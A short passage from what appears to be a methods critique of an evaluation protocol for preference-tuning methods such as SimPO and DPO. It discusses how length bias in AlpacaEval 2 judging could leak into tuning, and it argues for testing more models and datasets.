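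The five steps also would not remove a bias that both sets of prompts share. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* changed only the word limit in the instructions given to one of its trained Llama 3 models, and the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 moved between 23% and 29%. A tuning search on any selection set scored this way could happen to find the favoured length, and the gain would appear on the test set too. Checking the six final models with a second judge would take another 4,830 judgements.

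The protocol also covers only one starting model and one dataset. In the experiments by Matrenok and colleagues, SimPO's lead over DPO ranged from 0 to 7.6 points across four combinations of model and dataset. With a fixed budget, researchers would probably learn more about the methods by adding a second model or dataset than by doubling the trials on the first.
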